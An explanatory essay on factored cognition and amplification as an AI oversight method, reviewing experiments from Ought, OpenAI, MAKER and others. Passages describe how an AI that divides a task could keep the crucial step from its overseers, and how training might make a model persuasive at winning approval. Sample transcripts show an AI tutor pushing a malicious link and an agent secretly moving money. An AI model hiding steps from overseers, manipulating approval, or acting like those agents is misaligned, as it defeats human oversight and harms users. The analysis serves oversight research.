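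The *factored cognition hypothesis* concerns only the first hope. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as any mechanism that breaks sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. The hypothesis is that enough of these tasks, combined in the right way, can solve any cognitive problem to an arbitrarily high standard. Ought posed this as a question and thought it reasonable to expect that the answer is no. If it were yes, people who each worked for 15 minutes could together match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and no task would require anyone to spend years learning. Ought still thought the hypothesis worth pursuing, because the attempt might produce systems that work well in practice even if they eventually reach a limit.

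In its research, Ought assumed that all the workers are well motivated, have the same background knowledge and leave after 15 minutes. A typical task for such a worker is to try to think of one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. This is close to what someone overseeing single steps does.

### Twenty-nine years of thought and nine seconds to read it

Ought illustrated the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. The copies are as capable and motivated as she is and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that she sees their answers immediately. Each copy may have 100 helpers of its own, and so on.

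With three levels below the person at the top, the tree contains

1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,101 workers.

At 15 minutes each, they think for about 252,500 hours in total, or roughly 29 years without a break. The person at the top still has only 15 minutes, so if she uses all her helpers and does nothing but read, she has nine seconds for each answer. About 99% of the workers are on the lowest level, and only the person at the top necessarily knows the original question.

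She can read more carefully if every worker asks fewer questions. With 20 helpers per worker instead of 100, she has 45 seconds for each answer, but the tree shrinks to 8,421 workers and their total thinking time falls from 29 years to about 88 days.

Nobody in a tree like this needs to hold the whole plan. The person at the top comes closest. She chose her 100 questions and knows why she asked each of them, so she has the outline that Marta lacked with her 14,600 quotas. But her outline covers only one level. Her helpers chose the next 10,000 questions, their helpers chose the million after that, and something she would object to may be hidden in any of them.

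Christiano and colleagues illustrated how this could happen in their 2018 paper, where they sketched how a tree might compare two designs for a public transport system. The first questions are which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to another about how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and that leads to one about "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much we care about the future for its own sake. This last question is about values and its answer might decide which design wins, yet it sits three levels below the top. The worker who answers it may not know that it concerns transport, and the person who chooses between the designs may see only a total cost for each.

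The paper acknowledges that combining answers requires value judgements, and expresses the hope that *A* will learn them. Another solution is to instruct the workers to send every value judgement back to the top, which would help whenever a worker recognises one. It would help less with Marta's schedule, because a worker who described the rotating quotas as taking turns might not realise that they had made a value judgement.

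A tree can also examine how parts of a plan interact, but only if someone asks about the interactions. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a person divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways in which the two might interact. Approving each part separately would miss the interactions. But a worker who can ask 100 helpers one question each can cover every part and every pair of parts only if there are at most 13 parts. Thirteen parts take 91 questions and fourteen take 105, not counting questions about groups of three.

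### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and his colleagues first tried the method on five small mathematical tasks, with a computer program in place of the human. The program could divide each question, and *A* had to learn to answer it.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Times the experiment consulted the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where is an item after *k* identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half the shuffles, then continue from there | 7,000 |
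| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Evaluate the two variables that define it, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all patterns matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first star with 0 and then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
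| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask the same question about it | 20,000 |

In the first task, σ is a shuffle that sends every item to a new position, and a question might be where item *x* ends up after 13 shuffles. The program uses the identity σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))). It asks *A* where *x* is after six shuffles, asks where an item in that position goes after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. *A* can answer the questions about six shuffles because it learned to answer them earlier from questions about three. After enough training, *A* answers the question about 13 without dividing it.

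*A* learned all five tasks almost as fast as a similar model that trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but it consulted the program at most 24,000 times on any task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Those consultations were enough for a second model to learn to imitate the program and take over its role, because dividing a question was much easier to learn than answering it.

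The experiments showed that the training loop can be stable without an external measure of success. They could not show that people can divide real problems, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results "don't shed any light" on this. The experiments also assumed, without testing, that the parts would combine into the right whole. For shuffles, this is a theorem: repeating a shuffle thirteen times is the same as repeating it six times, then six more, then once, so nobody who accepts the parts could object to the whole. No such theorem connects a year's fishing schedule with its daily quotas, so someone could accept every quota and still object to the schedule. Later work used people in place of the program. Ought, for instance, had participants evaluate arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

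After distillation, *A* can answer a question directly and no longer goes through the steps that *H* used. According to the paper, the trained agent might solve a task in a completely different way, which is a benefit because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that the people in the tree judged *A*'s training data and not its reasoning. An overseer who wants to know why *A* recommends a plan may have no tree to look up, which matters more for real plans than for shuffles.

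### Whether short thoughts can solve hard problems

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published it with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky asked how a tree of workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop after that day could ever invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a technique for training neural networks. He chose this technique because no everyday comparison explains it. A second derivative can be compared to acceleration, but using Hessian-free optimisation in a design requires a real mathematical understanding of calculus, which none of the workers has time to acquire.

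Christiano thought that such a tree could do things that looked even harder to him, and proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, he considered a tree with ten levels, where each worker has a day and can ask ten questions. His rough guess was that it could get from no calculus to about general relativity, at least if workers can also pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. A tree of that size would contain about 1.1 billion workers and use about three million years of thought.

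The example of explaining an air conditioner in pieces to a 10th-century householder supports Christiano less than it might seem to, because the explainer already understands the machine and can choose pieces that each require little background. The workers in the tree have to find the pieces first, and it is hard to ask the right question about a subject they don't yet understand. Someone who works on a problem for years can learn from one bad question how to ask a better one, thousands of times over. Each worker in the tree has a day to do this, and she must fit everything she has understood into a written answer before she leaves.

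Human organisations offer some mixed evidence. A tree whose members do small tasks and report upwards is much like a bureaucracy, and adding layers to a bureaucracy doesn't usually make it cleverer. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that copies of *A* should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no careers or rivalries, since training gives them no aim except to answer the question, and they can work one after another. Their collaboration need not be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, training can use the difference.

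This removes the conflicts of interest in an organisation but leaves its problems of information. If a laptop's fan is too noisy, the best remedy may be to rewrite the software that overheats the processor, but somebody has to know about both the fan and the software to see this. Engineers who work together therefore spend much of their time explaining their parts to each other, which workers with 15 minutes and little context cannot do. But a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while developers could train one model in a very elaborate procedure and then copy it a million times.

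Some problems clearly divide well, as assembly lines show. But a general method for making AI safe would have to divide nearly every problem that matters, including the problem of checking the other workers. The method could fail if even one essential piece can't be divided.

### Whether a capable tree does what its members intend

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even to a tree that could solve every problem. He called Christiano's arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese takes part in a Chinese conversation by following rules for manipulating symbols. If the conversation includes ordering dinner, that person has no influence on what is ordered. Similarly, if good people carry out the steps of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness doesn't affect its result. Permission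 to break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when the computation was being used for harm.

Christiano answered that he had never argued aligned parts must form an aligned whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do not do this, combine them in a way that adds ability but not harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that aligned workers could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the scheme would then be "back to square one".

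If Christiano is right, nothing in the tree works against its principal, but she still might not intend the tree's plans. Marta's schedule relied on a relation between boats and fish that no human had in mind, and this could happen without a hostile AI. Christiano could accept this without giving up his claim, because he defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do.

Harmful optimisation may also be difficult to keep out. Suppose *H* asks several copies of *A* for a plan and stops at the first one she likes. If *A* learns from these episodes, each round of training favours whatever wins her agreement fastest, and after several rounds *A* may have become very good at persuading her, although nobody intended that.

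Selection could do the same to messages inside the tree. If one in 10,000 of the million workers on the lowest level returns something alarming and false, a hundred such messages enter the tree. Each must get past two people to reach the top, and the messages that readers find hardest to ignore are the most likely to get through, even if everyone involved is honest and doing their best.

A reliable imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid some of these dangers. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to test that the program solves them, but very hard to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. If an AI imitated a human programmer exactly, its program would contain a hidden transmitter only if the human's would. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach,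 but he doubted that it was practical. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, and would already be dangerous.

Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, but he hoped to make imperfect imitations safe in two ways. In *informed oversight*, a more capable overseer examines a weaker agent's reasoning to detect what its actions are designed to do. Other techniques would find the situations in which an agent is likely to behave worst. Both problems were unsolved, and he told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The safety of the tree would thus depend on methods for understanding AI systems from the inside as well as on dividing the work.

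The workers also need to know enough to recognise a bad task. Someone deciding whether a letter may leave out a fact must know who will read the letter and why. If her employer tells her everything relevant, her task is no longer small. If he gives her instructions that cover every case, he has already done most of the thinking the tree was supposed to do. She could ask for more context, but only if she notices that she needs it, and the amnesiac self-torturer never noticed that anything was missing.

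Christiano wrote that the more guarded the human in HCH is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect her interests. He hoped for both, but did not know whether a prudent person could achieve them together. A very guarded worker might refuse every question whose purpose she could not see. That would protect her principal, but she would have to refuse nearly all of the small tasks, which Ought designed for people "who don't know the big picture".

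## Ought's experiment in judging an argument one step at a time

In an early experiment, Ought tested whether people can recognise a bad step in an argument without knowing the wider context. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes how participants each saw and judged one step of an argument about a film review they had not read. The researchers then combined the judgements to see whether they could separate true claims from false ones, as the factored cognition hypothesis gives reason to hope.

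### How the judges worked

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false, and then built a case for it either way. This case, called a *claim tree*, had the main claim at the top, several subclaims supporting it, and short quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes to cast doubt on each step.

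Judges of the top step saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Judges of a lower step saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. At least four people judged each step.

Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to turn the judges' estimates into a verdict. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile of their estimates is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold. The main claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

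The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The full trees contained 207 steps, a little over four each. Ought collected 2,722 judgements in total, including some of simpler trees, where quotes supported the main claim directly, and some of claims with no evidence. People who saw only a claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so they could not have relied on what they already knew about the films.

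### What passed and what failed

With the settings that worked best for the full trees, the results were:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

*Precision* is the share of passed claims that were true, here 10 of 11, or 0.91. *Recall* is the share of true claims that passed, 10 of 24, or 0.42. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were correct, 34 of 49, or 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

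If the claims were an AI's plans, low precision would mean that harmful plans get through, and low recall would mean that the AI loses most of its good ones. Ought cared most about precision, so it looked for the settings with the highest recall among those that kept precision above 0.80. It did this after seeing the data, so the figures are probably too favourable. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, twelve true claims and about nine false ones passed, and precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Even with the best settings, passing one more false claim would have reduced precision from 0.91 to 0.83.

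The best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile lies just above the lowest estimate, so in practice one judge who thought a step very unlikely could veto it. Vetoes helped because the participants tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert knew the claim was false, so averaging would have hidden the doubts of the few who noticed a fault. A veto also works when ten judges each object to a different step, since any one objection would stop the plan.

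The same rule rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Because any one step can veto a claim, the rule quickly becomes stricter as steps are added. If the steps pass independently, a 19% chance of failing at each step reduces a true claim's chance of passing to 42% over 4.2 steps and to about 13% over ten.

Different people often gave the same step very different estimates, so evidently many of Ought's steps weren't easy to judge, even though they were short. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a similar problem in AI safety research. They argue that dividing a task helps its overseers only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they expect some parts to still need judgements on which experts disagree.

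The experiment also did not establish that more division is better. At their own best settings, the simpler trees, with one step each, let through nine true claims and two false ones, almost the same result as the full trees. Some judges of the full trees also had more to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought said that it still had to show a clear advantage for deeper trees.

The employees who wrote the claims knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a two-level tree would support best. Most of the claims were also close to explicit statements in the reviews. An AI's plan for a fishery would require much longer inferences.

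### Evidence that no judge saw

Ought examined nine false claims that passed at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. Missing evidence contributed to eight of these errors, overly complicated steps contributed to eight, and both contributed to seven.

One of the false claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

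- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who takes all four subclaims as true will probably accept the main claim. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims shows that he was glad about the politics in particular. As with intention, a person can be glad about something under one description and not under another. The judges accepted the description about politics because nothing they were shown mentioned the artistic treatment.

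Here an alert judge might have noticed the gap. In other trees, she could have reasoned perfectly and still been wrong. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a movie about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom, as is clear from elsewhere in the review, has graduated from college.

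Let *S* be the claim, *q* the quotes and *t* the full text of the review. Ought described the situation as

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is more likely than not given the quotes alone, and very unlikely given both the quotes and the review. A judge who sees only the quotes and answers 60% has made no error, so asking her to think harder would not correct her answer. The amnesiac self-torturer likewise made no error when he accepted another turn of the dial.

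The rebuttals were supposed to supply the context the judge lacked, but each could only quote the review, in at most 200 characters, and the relevant context might be scattered over 5,000 characters. The second expert could see that the argument about the Chinese film was bad but could not explain why, because the reviewer never wrote what they were *not* glad about.

People also find it hard to notice omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when errors were inserted into written chains of reasoning, omissions were the hardest for both human readers and language models to detect. A model that checked the same items five times caught every contradiction all five times, but caught only 42% of the omissions even once. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI assistant will notice the missing evidence for her. Marta's first explanation of the fishing schedule was also misleading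 because of what it left out.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, as claims with their own evidence. It also proposed making each step simpler, which requires a larger tree, and giving judges better instructions and more practice. Ought had not tested these remedies and wrote that it could not be confident they would work.

With simpler steps, each judge might see even less of the evidence. Free-form rebuttals look more promising, because someone who has read everything can tell the judge what is missing. The protection then depends on that person's honesty and skill as well as the judge's. If an AI wrote the plan and no human understands it as a whole, another AI would have to write the rebuttals.

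### True claims that failed

Twelve true claims failed at the same settings. In six of these cases, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for the expert to make a convincing small tree from it. Ought gives the example of a paragraph from a film review that describes the daily humiliations of a woman called Ruth. She gets stuck in traffic behind a truck that belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the book she is reading. The whole paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality.

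Combining judgments of the parts can therefore also fail in the other direction, by rejecting a whole that deserves to pass because its parts don't seem to support it. For example, an unusual plan may work because its many small measures fit together, but an overseer who wants a reason for each measure on its own may reject all of them.

Mistakes in writing the claims or choosing the quotes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve errors, and Ought thought that more review of the experts' work would help prevent them. It also recommended deeper trees for indirect evidence, to leave room to discuss such nuances.

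### Ten minutes on somebody else's problem

In the film-review experiment, the organisers withheld context. An earlier trial suggests that people can also lack context when everything is in front of them. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a project that Goldhaber led with advice from Ought, in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles between September and November 2018. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen any of it before.

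One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay teams started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. One line of their code contained a mistake that was never fixed. Every player could have read that line, but each had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand the puzzle and the program well enough to spot the mistake.

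A participant recalled in a comment that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which could take a whole turn to read. He made the most progress when the next step was clear and he could do it without understanding the rest. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A person can write or check such a test without knowing the larger problem, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on what it is for. But he said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

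The relay is weak evidence about factored cognition in general. Its players worked in a line instead of a tree, and they had little chance to develop a method. Each puzzle received an average of only 72 minutes of work. Goldhaber himself thought little could be concluded, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software might explain the failures.

### When an AI divides the question

People divided the work in both of these trials. Language models can now do this themselves, though not always well. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break questions into subquestions. They found the subquestions generally sensible, but sometimes nobody could answer one without further context.

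Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a method in which an AI and a person share the work of answering a question. OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini divided the question into subtasks, answered each one, and gave a confidence score for each answer. A person had to answer any subtask with a score below 0.8 and could also correct the model's other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it divided a question into about nine subtasks and sent fewer than two to the person.

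The researchers tried this on questions where the model had been least confident. Most participants were experienced at evaluating AI output but were not experts in the subjects. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 122 test questions for each arrangement. Where several people answered a question, the majority vote was used.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Divided between AI and people |
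|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very difficult exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deceptive behaviour by an AI | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 46 (37.7%) | 36 (29.5%) |

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that delegating subtasks improved human accuracy on these questions, but their overall figures show that it lowered accuracy. The deception questions account for the whole shortfall. On the other 105 questions, the divided method got 36 right, people alone got 34, and the AI alone got 32. These differences are too small to mean much.

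In the deception questions, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get its user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided this question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model created 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself.

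Perfect answers to all of those subtasks could still have left the deception undetected, because people were never given the important step to judge. Whoever divides a task also decides what its overseers will be asked, so an AI trying to hide something could deliberately keep the important step from them, as GPT-5-mini did by accident.

Decomposition also failed on some logic puzzles. The model translated each statement into formal notation with complete confidence but created no subtask for finding a solution that satisfied all the statements together, which was what made the puzzles hard. On some of the science questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask and was still wrong. It sent a person only the subtasks it doubted, so nobody saw these subtasks or had a chance to catch the mistakes.

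The method worked best for facts that had to be looked up one after another, such as which politician took office in the year of some other event. Each fact can be checked separately by someone who doesn't know what it is for. About half of the subtasks for these questions went to people, but almost none did for the questions about long stories, so the better score on the stories is little evidence about human judgement.

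### Telling people what the parts are for

An obvious fix is to keep the purpose of the whole task in view. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a much larger follow-up with 416 people and 3,957 items. The AI now stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask contributed to it. It could also split a subtask further if the answer was still uncertain.

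People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items, and people with this help were right on 64.5%. Human accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on items that the AI Gemini answered correctly when tested separately, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. The average still went up slightly because Gemini was right on about 63% of the items.

For oversight, the loss matters more than the gain, because an overseer is there to catch the AI's mistakes. Unaided people were right and Gemini wrong on 13.2% of all items, but with the subtasks that share dropped to about 8%. People also became worse at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans alone and 84.9% with the subtasks, although they became better at recognising safe plans.

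The participants may have deferred to the AI. On a set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none blank, so people mainly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so something other than the form of help may explain part of the difference. The result fits with *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging answers with AI help. The new forms of assistance brought no overall advantage in either study.

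If deference is the problem, changing what people see and when they see it may help. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research on fact-checking, in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. They also suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice, and testing this on questions that the AI answers wrongly with high confidence.

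## Book summaries and a million-move puzzle assembled from small steps

When GPT-5-mini divided questions about deception into subtasks, it left out the deception. People can prevent such mistakes by choosing the subtasks themselves before any model starts work. OpenAI did this in 2021 to summarise whole novels, and researchers at the technology company Cognizant did it in 2025 to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves. The summaries were usually worse than a person's, while the puzzle solution had no errors. Much of the difference comes from how much information each step required about the others.

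### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model on a task that takes people too long to judge. OpenAI paid labellers to write and compare summaries, and they needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The models came from the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 1,500 words, at once, while the books in the training data averaged more than 100,000 words.

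A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 chunks. The model summarised each chunk, the program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. This process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. It usually took four rounds, and the researchers aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold in most of them. With each piece of text, the model received summaries of what came before it, as far as they fitted, but nothing from later in the book.

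Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries. A second model learned to predict which summaries the labellers preferred, and reinforcement learning adjusted the summariser to score well on those predictions. Training began with the chunks at the start of each book, because every later task depends on decent earlier summaries. Once the summaries of these chunks looked reasonable, the researchers added the first task of combining them, and later added tasks from the whole tree. This is a version of iterated amplification in which a program does all the dividing and no final model learns to do the whole task at once.

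After the second stage, the model could already summarise whole books. Training on the full tree brought no clear improvement, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent, so the feedback probably became less reliable higher up the tree.

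For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, summarised it, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, and the researchers concluded that the model had matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were still significantly worse than human ones.

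The method saved a great deal of human effort, since a labeller could do more than 50 of the small tasks in the time it took to read and summarise one book. It also left a record that lets a reader trace a surprising fact in the final summary down through the tree to the passage it came from. Someone overseeing an AI's plan would want to be able to do the same.

### What one chunk cannot reveal

The summaries often read like lists of events. The model mixed up characters, and one of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Summaries of whole books also received lower ratings than the model's output on any of the separate tasks.

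Wu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A labeller could therefore correctly give full marks to an accurate summary of an inaccurate one. The researchers wanted labellers to check the original book when something looked wrong, but this would have complicated the work, and their models could not take in enough text.

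Some errors began at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage might well have accepted this. The instructions allowed writers to mark doubtful points with a bracketed "maybe", but this only helps a reader who suspects another interpretation.

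Labellers judged summaries mainly on accuracy, coherence and *coverage*, which meant including everything important and nothing unimportant. Accuracy can pass from one level to the next. If every summary states only what follows from its input, and the original chunks aren't misleading on their own, then the final summary states only what is true of the book. Coverage is not step-checkable, because the importance of a detail depends on the rest of the book. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, which the model doesn't have when it summarises the first. A book's main theme may be the resentment between two characters, shown only in small remarks spread over hundreds of pages. Each summary can reasonably omit its one remark, and the theme is then missing when the model combines the summaries. "Causes no noticeable pain" is not step-checkable for much the same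 reason.

Summaries are more useful when whoever summarises a chunk knows what to look for. In a small informal check, ordinary summaries gave correct answers to 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts. When the researchers included the question in the instructions for every chunk and every later summary, the number rose to 29. But the whole tree has to be run again for each question, and somebody has to think of the question first.

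Restricting the model's input also did not stop it from using other knowledge. When the researchers gave it a *Harry Potter* book with many characters renamed, including Voldemort, its summary still used the name Voldemort. Its summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model working on one small step will use only the information in that step.

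### A million moves, one at a time

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *D* discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, chose this puzzle because the leading models of the time could reliably solve it only with five or six discs. Their system, MAKER, made a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contained the rules, the current arrangement of the discs, the previous move, and a strategy that was the same every time:

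- If the previous move did not move the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc.

The model answered with its move and the new arrangement, which went into the next request.

So the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say so, and distinguish the *insights* needed to find a strategy from the *execution* needed to follow it. They also note that models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody provides one. The strategy was a standard solution long before language models existed.

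*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes another test, which gave models an even more explicit method for choosing the disc. The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, determines which disc to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third position from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. With this rule, a person could work out the correct disc for any of the million moves without looking at any other move.

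### Voting until one answer leads

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is right on 99.9% of steps completes 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time, and has practically no chance of completing a million.

MAKER overcame this by asking for each move several times and accepting an answer only when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one. For every series of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which each vote goes the other way and the wrong answer wins. The first series contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, it gives the odds that the right answer wins. Its probability of winning is

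*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the probability of completing all *n* steps is *P*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.99, the odds in favour of a single answer are 99 to 1. If an answer must lead by three votes, they rise to 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. For the whole puzzle this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Average number of moves per error, at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of solving the puzzle, at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of solving the puzzle, at *p* = 0.999 |
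|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,802 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 970,300 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 96 million | 99% | Over 99.99% |

At *p* = 0.99, reaching a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per move on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with a million times as many steps would need roughly twice the lead.

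Voting also required small steps, because MAKER counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, and long answers rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each request. By their formula, at *p* = 0.99, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

For the full puzzle they used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and required a lead of three votes. They discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

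One move needed 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. The prompt listed the discs on one peg from bottom to top, beginning with 14 and ending with 2. In the wrong answers, the model mistook 14 for the top disc and concluded that disc 13 could go there. The formula assumes independent errors, but this arrangement seems to have encouraged the same mistake repeatedly. The right answer still won, and its lead grew when the researchers collected more votes.

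*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", in contrast to checks that determine logically whether an answer is correct. A few lines of code could have checked every move of this puzzle that way. Voting is more useful for tasks where no such program exists, but it is also harder on those tasks to find out whether the model is right more than half the time.

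### When one step is usually wrong

If *p* is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. When a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer has a 23% chance of winning the vote with a required lead of three, and less than a 2% chance with a required lead of ten.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of *n* coloured pieces stand on a row of squares and must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Here too, every request included the winning strategy. When OpenAI's o4-mini made one move at a time, the method failed for *n* above 11, even with voting, although a game with 12 pieces on each side takes only 168 moves.

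The model made almost no errors on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It could not recover from a wrong move, because each later request contained only the arrangement that the mistake had produced. Average accuracy can hide this problem, since a model that always gets the same one of 168 moves wrong never finishes the game even though it is right 99.4% of the time.

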